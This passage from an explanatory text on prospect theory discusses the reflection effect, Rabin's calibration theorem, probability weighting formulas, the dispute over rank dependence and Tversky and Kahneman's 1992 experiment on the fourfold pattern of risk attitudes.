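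A better objection is that the bonuses were imaginary, and people may ignore money they never received. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin’s paradox*, made a similar comparison with 77 students in Rotterdam and some real payments. Two students in each of the four sessions, picked at random, played out one of their choices. The students faced two descriptions of the same final amounts, €11 for sure or a roughly even chance of €22 or €1:

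- One description started them with €11 and offered a bet to win €11 or lose €10. The share who refused the bet was 78%.
- The other started them with €1 and offered either a sure €10 or a chance of €21. The share who took the sure €10 was 62%.

The gap of 16 percentage points is much smaller than the one in Problems 11 and 12, and it was only just significant. The bet also mixed a gain with a loss, and the possible loss made students more cautious, which fits loss aversion rather than the reflection effect. But under a theory based on final wealth, there should be no systematic gap between the two descriptions.

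The reference point can depend on whether a person has accepted a recent loss. Kahneman and Tversky imagine someone who has just lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now have either a sure 1,000 or an even chance of 2,000. Someone who has accepted the loss sees two possible gains and will probably take the sure 1,000. Someone who has not accepted it sees a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or breaking even, and will be more inclined to gamble.

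### Utility of gains and losses

A defender of expected utility theory can drop the assumption that utility depends on total wealth and keep the rest of the theory. Harry Markowitz, the economist who founded modern portfolio theory, proposed in 1952 that people attach utility to gains and losses instead. *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis* recounts his informal survey, in which people preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1 to a sure 10 cents, but a sure $1 million to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. The pattern reversed for losses, where people were cautious over small amounts and risk seeking over large ones. Markowitz therefore drew a utility curve with concave and convex regions on both sides of zero.

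A utility of gains and losses can explain Problems 11 and 12. People take the sure gain in Problem 11 if a gain of 500 is more than half as good as a gain of 1,000. They gamble in Problem 12 if a loss of 500 is more than half as bad as a loss of 1,000. Gains and losses are on separate parts of the curve, so both conditions can hold.

Prospect theory also explains an observation that A. C. Williams published in 1966. His participants were indifferent between no bet and a bet with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. They were also indifferent between a sure loss of 100 and an 80% chance of losing 200. Subtracting 100 from every outcome in the first choice gives the outcomes in the second. Yet people needed a 65% chance of the better result to accept the first gamble and only a 20% chance to accept the second.

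Theorists disagree about whether a theory that assigns utility to gains and losses still counts as expected utility theory. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that the economist Ariel Rubinstein treated expected utility as an abstract mathematical theory that could apply to such outcomes. They themselves regard "utility of income", a common name for the idea, as reference dependence under another label. On either view, a person who judges gains and losses can make opposite choices between the same final amounts, depending on how the amounts are described.

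Even this version fails if each utility is multiplied by its probability. The proof uses Problems 7' and 8'. Let u be any utility of gains and losses, with u(0) = 0, so the utility of a loss is negative.

In Problem 7', 92% of 66 people preferred a 45% chance of losing 6,000 to a 90% chance of losing 3,000. For someone who maximises expected utility, this means

.45 u(−6,000) > .90 u(−3,000).

Dividing by .45 gives

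u(−6,000) > 2u(−3,000).

In Problem 8', 70% preferred a 0.2% chance of losing 3,000 to a 0.1% chance of losing 6,000. This means

.002 u(−3,000) > .001 u(−6,000).

Dividing by .001 gives

2u(−3,000) > u(−6,000).

The two conclusions contradict each other. Because the utilities are negative, the first, from Problem 7', means that losing 6,000 is less than twice as bad as losing 3,000, while the second, from Problem 8', means that it is more than twice as bad.

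No curve can satisfy both, whether concave, convex or wavy. Using total wealth instead does not help. For someone with wealth W, u(−6,000) becomes u(W − 6,000) − u(W) and u(−3,000) becomes u(W − 3,000) − u(W), and the same two lines follow. The contradiction therefore applies to Bernoulli's, Friedman and Savage's, and Markowitz's curves.

### Could the contradiction come from random errors?

The proof applies to a single person who makes both popular choices. If the same 66 people answered both problems, as the equal sample sizes suggest, at least 62% of them made both choices. A defender of expected utility theory can still attribute these choices to random errors, which are more likely when the chances are as small as in Problem 8'.

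Errors can explain only part of the pattern. If everyone maximises expected utility and picks the option they really prefer at least half the time, at least 84% must really prefer the chance of losing 6,000 in Problem 7' for 92% to choose it. The other 16% could add at most 8 percentage points by mistake. The 84% must then also prefer the chance of losing 6,000 in Problem 8'. At most half of them, or 42% of everyone, could pick the other option by mistake. Even if the remaining 16% all picked it too, the total would be 58%, but 70% actually chose it.

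With 66 respondents, a gap of 12 points is about two standard errors, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. Problems 3' and 4' also contradict each other if one takes both majorities at face value, but the same limit of 58% applies to them, and that is exactly the share observed in Problem 4'. Random errors could therefore produce that pair of results, so the case against expected utility for losses depends much more on Problems 7' and 8'.

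The remaining way out is to change how probabilities enter. Prospect theory replaces them with decision weights, and the contradiction disappears if doubling a tiny chance does not double its weight. Suppose that losing 6,000 feels 1.8 times as bad as losing 3,000, and take some invented weights:

- Chances of 90% and 45% have weights of .75 and .40. The likely smaller loss then has a badness of .75 × 1 = .75, and the less likely larger loss .40 × 1.8 = .72, so the person gambles on the larger loss.
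- Chances of 0.2% and 0.1% have weights of .015 and .010. The smaller loss now has a badness of .015 × 1 = .015, and the larger loss .010 × 1.8 = .018, so the person prefers the smaller loss.

The factor of 1.8 reflects the flattening of the value function. Kahneman and Tversky repeated their split-prize question with losses, and 70% of 64 people preferred a 25% chance of losing 6,000 to a 25% chance of losing 4,000 and a separate 25% chance of losing 2,000. Most of them found the single large loss less bad than the two smaller ones together.

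### Rabin's calibration theorem

The argument so far depends on choices about large imaginary sums, but the economist Matthew Rabin challenged the utility of wealth using an ordinary refusal of a small bet. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, considers a person who turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. If this person maximises expected utility, has a concave utility curve and would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any sum, however large.

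This is because, in expected utility theory, a person refuses the small bet only if the value of extra money falls very quickly as their wealth grows. We can call the utility of the last $10 the person owns one unit.

- Refusing the bet means that the next $11 would add at most one unit.
- After gaining that $11, the person would refuse the bet again, so the following $11 adds no more than the $10 just below it. Those are the ten least valuable dollars of the previous eleven, so they contain at most 10/11 of its utility.
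- Each further $11 adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before. All the money in the world therefore adds at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.
- In the other direction, each $10 lost costs at least as much as the $10 lost before it plus a tenth of the $10 before that. The first two cost at least 1 unit each, the third 1.1, the fourth 1.2 and the tenth about 2. Losing $100 costs at least 14 units.

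No prize can be worth more than 11 units, so no prize can make up for a loss of 14. Rabin calculates that the 880th extra dollar would be worth at most 1/2,000 as much as a dollar the person already has. Extra money does not lose value that fast for anyone, so the curvature of utility cannot explain why people refuse the small bet.

The weak point is the assumption that the person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. Rabin shows that refusing over a limited range of wealth is enough to produce absurd results. Someone who refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, refuse an even bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670. There is also some evidence that people refuse such bets over a wide range of wealth. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe an experiment by James Cox and others in which 41 German students chose between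 a sure amount and an even chance of €110 more or €100 less. Most preferred the sure amount at every level tested, from €3,000 to €110,000, but they had only a small chance of playing for these sums.

Probability weighting could also explain why people refuse the $10 and $11 bet. If they give an even chance of winning a weight below 10/21, or about .476, and the loss gets the rest, they will refuse even with a straight utility curve. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this with students, 88% of whom refused an even bet to win €11 or lose €10. They then measured each student's decision weights for gains and losses and adjusted the odds until the two weights were equal, and 87% refused the adjusted bet. The students' utility curves were straight over these amounts, and a loss counted about twice as much as a gain of the same size, which leaves loss aversion as the explanation for these refusals.

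Rabin's theorem is about caution rather than gambling on losses, but it weakens the same defence. If a utility curve over wealth must be almost straight across modest stakes, it cannot explain strong attitudes to modest risks, whether people avoid those risks or seek them.

### Description and advice

These results show that expected utility theory does not describe how many people choose, but not that people ought to depart from what it recommends. Kahneman and Tversky accept that the departures they describe lead to inconsistencies that people would normally correct if they noticed them. They repeat in 1992 that prospect theory is descriptive, not normative.

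Kahneman and Tversky suggest that stating a problem in terms of final assets may be the most effective way to stop people gambling on losses. Someone facing Problem 12 would then choose between 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, with no outcome described as a loss. Risk seeking should largely disappear, except for gambles with a small chance of winning.

But the failure makes it harder to give advice based on the theory. Decision analysts often ask clients to choose between imaginary gambles, work out the clients' utilities from the answers and recommend the option with the highest expected utility. In their 1977 draft, Kahneman and Tversky argue that such answers do not reveal a consistent utility of wealth. A client who gambles in Problem 3' might appear to have a convex utility curve, and the analyst would then recommend more gambling, even though the client may only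 have been reacting to the word "lose".

Bleichrodt and colleagues report wide, though not universal, agreement that it is irrational to let a reference point set by the wording affect a choice, and more irrational than weighting probabilities. Some people defend breaking the independence axiom, as probability weighting does, but it is harder to defend answering the same question about the same final amounts in two different ways. Rabin still considers expected utility theory useful for understanding why people insure against large losses.

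### How far does the reflection effect go?

The results above show that the majority preference reverses when gains become losses, but not that each person's preferences reverse. In 1980, John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker argued that this reversal was much weaker within individuals than the group results suggested.

Majorities can be misleading here. In Problem 4, 65% chose the chance of winning 4,000, and in Problem 4', 58% chose the chance of losing 3,000. If people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, 52% would still show reflection in one direction or the other (.65 × .58 + .35 × .42). Problems 3 and 3' are more informative. If the same 95 people answered both, at least 72% must have chosen the sure gain in Problem 3 and the gamble in Problem 3'.

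Tversky and Kahneman replied in 1992 that critics had underestimated the pattern for two reasons. First, single answers are noisy, and a person may value the same gamble differently from one session to the next. Second, prospect theory lets the curves for gains and losses vary independently, so the people who are most cautious about gains need not be the most risk seeking about losses. In their own experiment, all 25 participants mostly avoided risk for likely gains and sought it for likely losses.

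Prospect theory also doesn't require every preference to flip between gains and losses. Suppose Clara has a linear value function and gives an 80% chance a weight of .61 for gains and .78 for losses.

- For gains, the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth .61 × 4,000 = 2,440 to her, so she takes the sure 3,000.
- For losses, the 80% chance of losing 4,000 is as bad as a sure loss of .78 × 4,000 = 3,120, so she accepts the sure loss of 3,000.

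Clara is risk seeking for the loss, because she would rather take the gamble than lose its average of 3,200 for sure. But she does not show the reflection effect in this pair of problems, so a test that counts only reversed choices would miss her risk seeking.

Peter Fishburn and Gary Kochenberger reviewed five studies that had measured the utility curves of thirty decision makers in business for gains and losses. Most of the curves were concave for gains and convex for losses, and only three people were risk averse for both. The sample is small, and the method is valid only if people weight outcomes by their probabilities, so some of the curvature may come from how people weight probabilities.

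**Very large losses.** Kahneman and Tversky say that the value function is "commonly" convex for losses, but they expect exceptions because diminishing sensitivity may not hold when a loss is intolerable. Their example is a loss that would force someone to sell their house and move to a worse neighbourhood. The dislike of losses may rise sharply near that point, so the person may accept a smaller sure loss to avoid the danger. Markowitz's respondents tended to do the opposite, seeking risk when losses were large and avoiding it when they were small. Both sets of answers were about imaginary money, and they don't establish how people behave when a loss would ruin them.

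**Real losses.** Tversky and Kahneman report that experiments with both real and hypothetical payoffs have confirmed risk seeking when people choose between a sure loss and a probable larger loss. Experiments with real losses are limited because researchers can hardly take large sums from volunteers. They usually pay participants first and deduct any losses from that payment. Bleichrodt and colleagues did this with a €10 participation fee, so no student could leave with less money than they had brought.

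Someone who thinks of the fee as already theirs will experience a deduction as a loss, but someone who thinks only about the total they will take home may see a smaller gain and should then be cautious, as people were in Problem 11. Bleichrodt and colleagues expected most students to count the deduction as a loss but acknowledged that some would not, so such an experiment may understate how much people gamble on losses. It also cannot reproduce a loss as large as the one in Problem 3', which was more than a typical family's monthly income.

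## How does a stated chance become a decision weight?

In prospect theory, a curve w turns each stated probability into a decision weight. The choices described in the last two sections restrict its shape, and Kahneman and Tversky worked out several of the curve's properties before they had a formula for it.

### What the choices imply

People give small chances more weight than their probability. If someone prefers a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 to a sure 5, then w(.001)v(5,000) > v(5). The value function flattens as gains grow, so 5,000 feels less than 1,000 times as good as 5. The weight w(.001) must therefore be more than .001.

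Small chances are also subadditive, which means that doubling the chance less than doubles the weight. In Problem 8, 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000, so

w(.001)v(6,000) > w(.002)v(3,000).

Since 6,000 feels less than twice as good as 3,000, w(.002) must be less than 2w(.001).

Larger chances have a property called subcertainty: the weights of an event and its complement add up to less than 1. It follows from the Allais-type choices in Problems 1 and 2:

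- People took a sure 2,400 over the gamble, so v(2,400) > w(.66)v(2,400) + w(.33)v(2,500).
- They took a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400, so w(.33)v(2,500) > w(.34)v(2,400).

Together these give [1 − w(.66)]v(2,400) > w(.34)v(2,400), and therefore w(.66) + w(.34) < 1. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman later fitted, the two weights are .51 and .34, which add up to .85. A sure outcome keeps its full weight of 1, which is why people find it so attractive compared with uncertain ones. The derivation uses numbers like Allais's, however, and later experiments with other numbers often found the pattern absent or reversed.

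Subproportionality means that dividing two chances by the same number brings the ratio of their weights closer to 1. The popular choices in Problems 3 and 4 imply that w(.80)/w(1) is smaller than w(.20)/w(.25), although both pairs of chances have a ratio of .80. In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec (1998) compares this with people's diminishing sensitivity to money, noting that certainty seems far better than a coin toss, while two chances in a million seem hardly better than one.

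### The two ends of the scale

The weighting curve lies above small probabilities and below large ones and rises slowly in between, so it has to climb steeply near 0 and near 1. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by diminishing sensitivity, the principle behind the value function. Under this principle, a change matters more the closer it is to a natural boundary. Gains and losses have one such boundary, the reference point, but probability has two, impossibility and certainty.

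The weighting curve describes people poorly when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. People may round a 1-in-10,000 chance down to nothing while simplifying the problem, or they may keep it and give it a weight many times its probability. Suppose one tenant ignores a 1-in-10,000 risk of a burst pipe and another gives it a weight of .004. Their average weight is .002, which is 20 times the probability but matches neither tenant's weight. Similarly, one person might treat a 99.99% chance as certain while another worries about the remaining 0.01%.

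### How a worse gamble can look better

The original theory weights each outcome separately, and this creates a problem when outcomes are nearly equal. Take two gambles:

- Gamble G has a 10% chance of $100.
- Gamble H has a 5% chance of $100 and a separate 5% chance of $99.

Suppose gamble G offers a 10% chance of $100, and gamble H offers a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. H never pays more than G and sometimes pays a dollar less, so economists say that G dominates H. But on the fitted curve a 10% chance has a weight of .186 and a 5% chance a weight of .132. With a straight value function, G is worth .186 × 100 = 18.6, while H is worth .132 × 100 + .132 × 99, or about 26. H comes out higher because splitting the 10% chance in two raises its total weight by more than 40%.

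Kahneman and Tversky dealt with this by assuming that people notice and discard dominated options before evaluating anything. But under that rule, the person above would have inconsistent preferences, choosing H over a sure $22 and the $22 over G, but G over H when shown both. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, report that most economists find the rule unsatisfactory and that applied work rarely uses it.

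The problem grows with the number of outcomes. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, describes a lottery with a 1% chance of each of 99 slightly different prizes between 1 and 1.001, and a 1% chance of nothing. Each 1% chance has a weight of about .055, so the prizes' weights add up to about 5.5. With Tversky and Kahneman's slightly curved value function, the lottery is worth as much as a sure 6.9, almost seven times its best prize.

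### Weights that depend on rank

The economist John Quiggin published a solution in 1982, and David Schmeidler independently developed one for uncertain events without stated odds. Tversky and Kahneman built it into the 1992 version of their theory, cumulative prospect theory. The curve now applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, and an outcome's weight is how much including it raises the curve's value.

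Consider a 10% chance of $100, an 80% chance of $50 and a 10% chance of $10.

1. The chance of getting at least $100 is 10%. The curve gives w(.10) = .186, which is the weight of the $100.
2. The chance of getting at least $50 is 90%, and w(.90) = .712. Subtracting the .186 already used leaves .526 for the $50.
3. The chance of getting at least $10 is 100%, and w(1) = 1. Subtracting .712 leaves .288 for the $10.

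The weights add up to 1. With a straight value function, the gamble is worth 18.6 + 26.3 + 2.9 = 47.8, below its expected value of 51. Treating the gamble as a sure $10, a 90% chance of $40 more and a 10% chance of another $50 gives the same total. This extends the original theory's rule of setting aside the amount a person is sure to win.

The best and worst prizes each have a 10% chance, but the worst gets the larger weight. A 10% chance of a prize near the middle, with a 45% chance of something better, would get a weight of only w(.55) − w(.45), or about .05. So in this version of the theory, whether a small chance is overweighted depends on whether the outcome is near the top, the bottom or the middle of the range.

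The rule also removes the problem with G and H. In gamble H, the $100 has a weight of .132 and the $99 has the remaining .054 of the total .186. H is therefore worth slightly less than G, as it should be. But people sometimes do choose a dominated gamble when its description hides the dominance, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that the new version can no longer explain those choices.

For losses, the ranking starts from the worst outcome, and the weights come from a separate curve. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die roll in which you win the number shown, in dollars, if it is even and lose that amount if it is odd. Each face has a probability of .167. On their fitted curves, winning 6 has a weight of .24, winning 4 a weight of .10 and winning 2 a weight of .08. Losing 5, 3 and 1 have weights of .23, .12 and .10. The six weights add up to about .87, and they need not add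 up to 1 when a gamble mixes gains and losses.

A model like Quiggin's has no reference point and ranks all outcomes on one scale. If an even chance of a gain has a weight of .42, an even chance of a loss must have a weight of .58. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that both weights were below .50 for all 25 of their participants, which supports ranking gains and losses separately.

### Formulas for the curve

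Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula, in which a single number γ sets the shape:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting formula, the decision weight equals the stated probability when the parameter γ is 1. Their median estimates of γ were .61 for gains and .69 for losses, and they found the formula a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between .05 and .95.

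Prelec derived a different formula from assumptions about preferences:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

This curve crosses the diagonal, where weight equals probability, at 1/e (about .37) for every α, because −ln p is 1 there and 1 raised to any power is 1. Its slope at that point is α. As α approaches 0, the curve becomes flat everywhere except at the ends.

The key assumption is compound invariance. Suppose Eva finds a sure $10,000 exactly as good as a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and a 1/2 chance of $10,000 exactly as good as a 1/6 chance of $30,000. Going from certainty to a 1/2 chance therefore cuts the decision weight by the same proportion as going from 1/2 to 1/6. Now suppose she must win each gamble twice in a row, so 1/2 becomes 1/4 and 1/6 becomes 1/36. If she likes some sure amount as much as a 1/4 chance of $30,000, compound invariance implies that she also likes a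 1/4 chance of that amount as much as a 1/36 chance of $30,000.

The formula has this property because squaring a probability doubles −ln p, which multiplies (−ln p)^α by 2^α whatever the probability. If two pairs of weights have equal ratios, the ratios therefore remain equal when all the probabilities are squared. Eva's two judgments imply an α of about .73.

The table compares Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains with Prelec's at α = .65, the value he used to compare his formula with other estimates.

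| Stated chance | Tversky and Kahneman's weight (γ = .61) | Prelec's weight (α = .65) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | .055 | .067 |
| 5% | .13 | .13 |
| 10% | .19 | .18 |
| 25% | .29 | .29 |
| 50% | .42 | .45 |
| 75% | .57 | .64 |
| 90% | .71 | .79 |
| 95% | .79 | .86 |
| 99% | .91 | .95 |

On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, going from 99% to 100% adds .088 to the decision weight, about 17 times the .005 added by going from 50% to 51%. On Prelec's curve, going from 99% to 100% adds .049, so the size of the certainty effect depends heavily on which formula a researcher picks.

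The formulas also differ for tiny chances, where only Prelec's curve remains subproportional. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, one chance in a million has about 66% of the weight of two in a million, and this ratio hardly changes as the chances shrink further. On Prelec's curve, the ratio is 83% and keeps rising towards 100%.

Both formulas use one number for two different things, how curved the line is and how high it lies. A third formula, called linear in log-odds, separates them:

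w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The name comes from writing the formula in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning. The logarithm of the weight's odds is then a linear function of the logarithm of the probability's odds, with slope γ and intercept ln δ. If γ is .7 and δ is 1, chances of 10%, 50% and 90% have weights of .18, .50 and .82. Lowering δ to .7 with γ unchanged reduces these weights to .13, .41 and .77. A person can thus be insensitive to differences in probability without being pessimistic, or the reverse. Prelec's formula also has a two-parameter version, which multiplies (−ln p)^α by a second parameter so that the crossing point can move.

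Researchers have not settled on one formula for turning a stated chance into a decision weight. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates from 166 papers. Tversky and Kahneman's formula accounted for 35% of them, Prelec's two-parameter formula for 27%, the linear-in-log-odds formula for 25% and Prelec's one-parameter formula for 13%.

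### The same curve without decision weights

*Prospect Theory in Betweenness Form for Binary Lotteries* (2025) argues that gambles with two outcomes cannot show that people weight probabilities at all. It applies this argument to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, whose evidence for the weighting curve comes entirely from such gambles. The paper's alternative relies on betweenness, which is weaker than independence and requires only that a mixture of two gambles is never better or worse than both of them.

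Take a linear log-odds curve with γ = .5 and δ = 1, and a straight value function. A 10% chance has odds of 1/9. The square root is 1/3, which corresponds to a weight of .25, so a 10% chance of $100 is worth $25. Now suppose that someone uses the true probabilities but looks for the sure amount at which the possible gain and the possible shortfall balance, after squaring both:

- Winning would bring $75 more than $25, and .10 × 75² = 562.5.
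- Losing would bring $25 less than $25, and .90 × 25² = 562.5.

This person also values the gamble at $25, and would value every other chance of $100 the same as the first person does. The working paper reports that the betweenness model fits the 1992 data even better than prospect theory once gambles that mix gains and losses are included, and it concludes that the 1992 experiment contains no evidence of probability weighting.

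That conclusion does not extend to all the evidence, because people on average liked the blends described earlier better than either of their parts, which breaks betweenness as well as independence. But the argument is still a good reason to test how weights work using gambles with more than two outcomes.

### Does rank matter?

Bernheim and Sprenger used gambles with three outcomes to test whether an outcome's weight depends on its rank. In one design, a gamble has a 40% chance of some prize X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. The experimenter raises the $24 by $5 and finds how far the $18 must fall to leave the person indifferent between the original gamble and the new one.

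The size of this cut does not depend on X in expected utility theory, or if people weight each outcome separately, because X is the same before and after. Under rank dependence, the cut should change when X moves past one of the other prizes. If X falls from $31 to $22, the $24 becomes the best prize, and its weight rises from w(.70) − w(.40) to w(.30).

The cut hardly changed. Across their tests, Bernheim and Sprenger estimated that the relative weights moved by between −3% and +3%, and they could never rule out zero change. The same participants also answered standard two-outcome questions, which gave the usual curve and implied changes of 20% to 40%. When the experimenters varied the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed, the weights again followed a curved pattern. People seemed to weight probabilities unevenly, but without regard to rank.

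A further experiment tested separate weighting by splitting one prize into two slightly different prizes with half the chance each. Separate weighting predicts that people will value the split gamble more, as with gambles G and H, but they valued it less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight outcomes separately but dislike gambles with many outcomes, and that the certainty effect is one case of this dislike.

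Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) defended rank dependence in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, arguing that the answers reflected mental shortcuts rather than preferences. One shortcut is to cross out X because it appears in both gambles, which would make rank irrelevant regardless of people's preferences. Bernheim and Sprenger had checked for this with a version in which the gambles had no prize in common, but Wakker replied that its questions were still too complicated and the differences of a few dollars too small for people to think hard about.

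Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, ran seven new versions with 697 online participants. They added pictures and training, reduced the number of decisions, raised the prizes up to sixteenfold and included questions without a shared prize. They also let X fall below the $18, where rank should matter most.

The table shows the cut for a 40% chance of X. The predictions use Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains and a linear value function. The 2022 results are averages across all seven versions, adjusted to a $5 increase.

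| Position of X | Cut predicted by rank dependence | Bernheim and Sprenger's first experiment | Bernheim and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prize | $1.76 | $4.34 | $4.39 |
| Middle prize | $3.41 | $4.32 | $4.34 |
| Worst prize | $10.24 | not tested | $4.47 |

Wakker was not persuaded. Three of the five versions with bigger prizes kept the $5 difference that people had to think about. Only one version with real payments used a larger difference, $20, and he noted a hint of rank dependence in its results. But the cut in that version was about 15% smaller when X was the middle prize than when it was the best, the opposite of what the usual curve implies.

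Other experiments give Wakker more support. In 2007 he, Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg used much the same method with larger differences between prizes. They mostly found rank dependence, although some weights changed when the ranks did not. Michael Birnbaum and William McIntosh found a stronger violation in 1996, when an outcome's weight fell although it should have risen under the theory. Steven Humphrey and Arjan Verschoor found the same violation in a 2004 study of small farmers in eastern Uganda.

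Wakker also counted studies of whether people dislike gambles with more outcomes. Three mostly found that they do, nine mostly found that they prefer them, and five found a roughly even mix. These results give only weak support to a new theory based on such a dislike.

The dispute has since narrowed somewhat. Wakker (2024) conceded in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* that his opponents' evidence for uneven weighting at fixed ranks did not depend on the measurements he had criticised. He accepts that this evidence goes against cumulative prospect theory, but regards it as a roundabout demonstration of a known effect, in which splitting an event changes its total weight.

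Neither rule works for every gamble. Separate weighting fits the nearly constant cuts in the table but puts an absurd value on a lottery with 99 prizes. Rank dependence values that lottery sensibly, but it doesn't fit the cuts. The choice matters most for gambles with three or more outcomes, such as a share price or an insurance policy with partial cover. Both versions of the theory use the same weight, w(p), for a gamble that pays a single prize or nothing, and simple two-outcome gambles make up more than 80% of the tasks in the studies that Imai and colleagues collected.

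## When do people seek risk, when do they avoid it, and how consistently?

Prospect theory implies that people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern. It follows largely from the weighting curve, which gives small chances too much weight and large chances too little. As a result, a long-shot prize seems more attractive and a remote loss more worrying than the odds justify, while a probable prize seems less attractive and a probable loss less worrying than it should.

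### The 1992 experiment

The main evidence comes from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, none with special training in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions several days apart and received $25 regardless of their choices. They considered 56 two-outcome gambles, 28 with possible gains and 28 with possible losses.

Tversky and Kahneman inferred what a gamble was worth to students from their choices, rather than asking directly. A computer showed the gamble, its expected value and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The computer then offered seven more amounts, closer together, around the point where the student switched. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest they rejected. If a student accepted one amount after rejecting a larger one, the computer discarded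 the answer and repeated the question.

The table gives the median certainty equivalents for four of the gambles. The last column covers every gamble of the same kind, where a low chance is 10% or less and a high chance is 50% or more.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | Share of choices that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | 78% risk seeking |
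| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | 88% risk averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | 80% risk averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | 87% risk seeking |

The typical student would pay $8 to avoid a risk with an average loss of $5, but at most $84 to avoid one with an average loss of $95.

Of the 25 students, 22 made most of their choices in the expected direction in each of the four categories. The other three usually took risks with unlikely losses, and one of them also avoided risk with unlikely gains.

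The pattern does not cover intermediate chances. The students' median value for a 25% chance of winning $100 was $25, which is risk neutral. For a 25% chance of losing $100, it was −$23.50, which is slightly risk seeking.

### Working through the model

Tversky and Kahneman fitted cumulative prospect theory to each student's answers and reported the median parameters. A gain of x has a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x has a value of −2.25x^0.88, so a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. The probability weights come from their 1992 weighting curves, with γ = .61 for gains and .69 for losses.

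For a 5% chance of $100, the calculation has four steps:

1. The curve gives a 5% chance a weight of .132.
2. The value of $100 is 100^0.88 = 57.5.
3. The value of the gamble is .132 × 57.5 = 7.6.
4. The sure amount with a value of 7.6 is 7.6^(1/0.88), or about $10.

The steps for losses are the same. The 2.25 has no effect there, because it multiplies both the gamble and the sure loss.

The next table compares the students' medians with the model's results for $100 gambles. It also shows the results when the value function is a straight line and only the weighting function is curved.

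| Chance | Gain: median | Gain: full model | Gain: weights only | Loss: median | Loss: full model | Loss: weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | $10 | $13 | −$8 | −$8 | −$11 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $29 | −$23.50 | −$25 | −$29 |
| 50% | $36 | $37 | $42 | −$42 | −$41 | −$45 |
| 75% | $52 | $53 | $57 | −$63 | −$59 | −$63 |
| 95% | $78 | $77 | $79 | −$84 | −$83 | −$85 |

The weights alone produce all four attitudes, which the value function alone cannot do. If people used true probabilities with the 0.88 curve, a 5% chance of $100 would be worth $3.30 to them, and a 5% chance of losing $100 would be as bad as a sure loss of $3.30. They would then avoid risk for all gains and seek it for all losses, however likely the outcome.

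The value function and the weighting function therefore reinforce each other when the outcome is likely and work against each other when it is unlikely. With the 1992 weights, a 5% chance of $100 is worth more than its expected value of $5 only if the exponent of the value function is above about .68. With a lower exponent, the value function curves sharply enough to cancel the overweighting of the small chance, and the theory no longer predicts risk seeking for this gamble.

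The model fits less well at the ends of the probability scale. It implies that doubling a prize doubles the gamble's certainty equivalent, so it predicts $7.50 for a 1% chance of $200 and about $15 for a 1% chance of $400. The median certainty equivalents were $10 and $12. For a 1% chance of losing the same amounts, it predicts −$5 and −$10, while the medians were −$3 and −$14.

**Gambles that mix gains and losses.** Some questions offered an even chance of losing a fixed sum or winning a larger one, and the possible win varied. The median student needed a possible win of $61 to accept a possible loss of $25. For losses of $50, $100 and $150, the median student needed possible wins of $101, $202 and $280, about twice the loss.

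Another question shows how much choices depend on whether an outcome is a loss. The students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount. They needed the larger amount to be $112, so it took an extra $62 in winnings to make up for an extra $30 in losses. In a second version, every fixed outcome was $70 higher, which turned the losses into gains. The students then needed only $29 more in the better outcome to make up for $30 less in the worse one.

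The median parameters overstate this effect. Together, they imply that a person needs a possible win of $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, well above the $202 that the students required.

### Is one person consistent?

The students answered six of the questions twice, in different sessions. The correlation between first and second answers averaged .55, so the first answers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the second.

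The students also showed little sign of a general taste for risk. Within each of the four categories, a student's valuations of different gambles had an average correlation of about .41, but correlations between categories were much weaker. Students who were especially cautious about likely gains were, if anything, slightly more willing to gamble on likely losses (a correlation of −.18). The same pattern held for unlikely gains and unlikely losses (−.23). Whether someone buys lottery tickets would therefore be a poor guide to whether they will gamble to avoid a probable loss.

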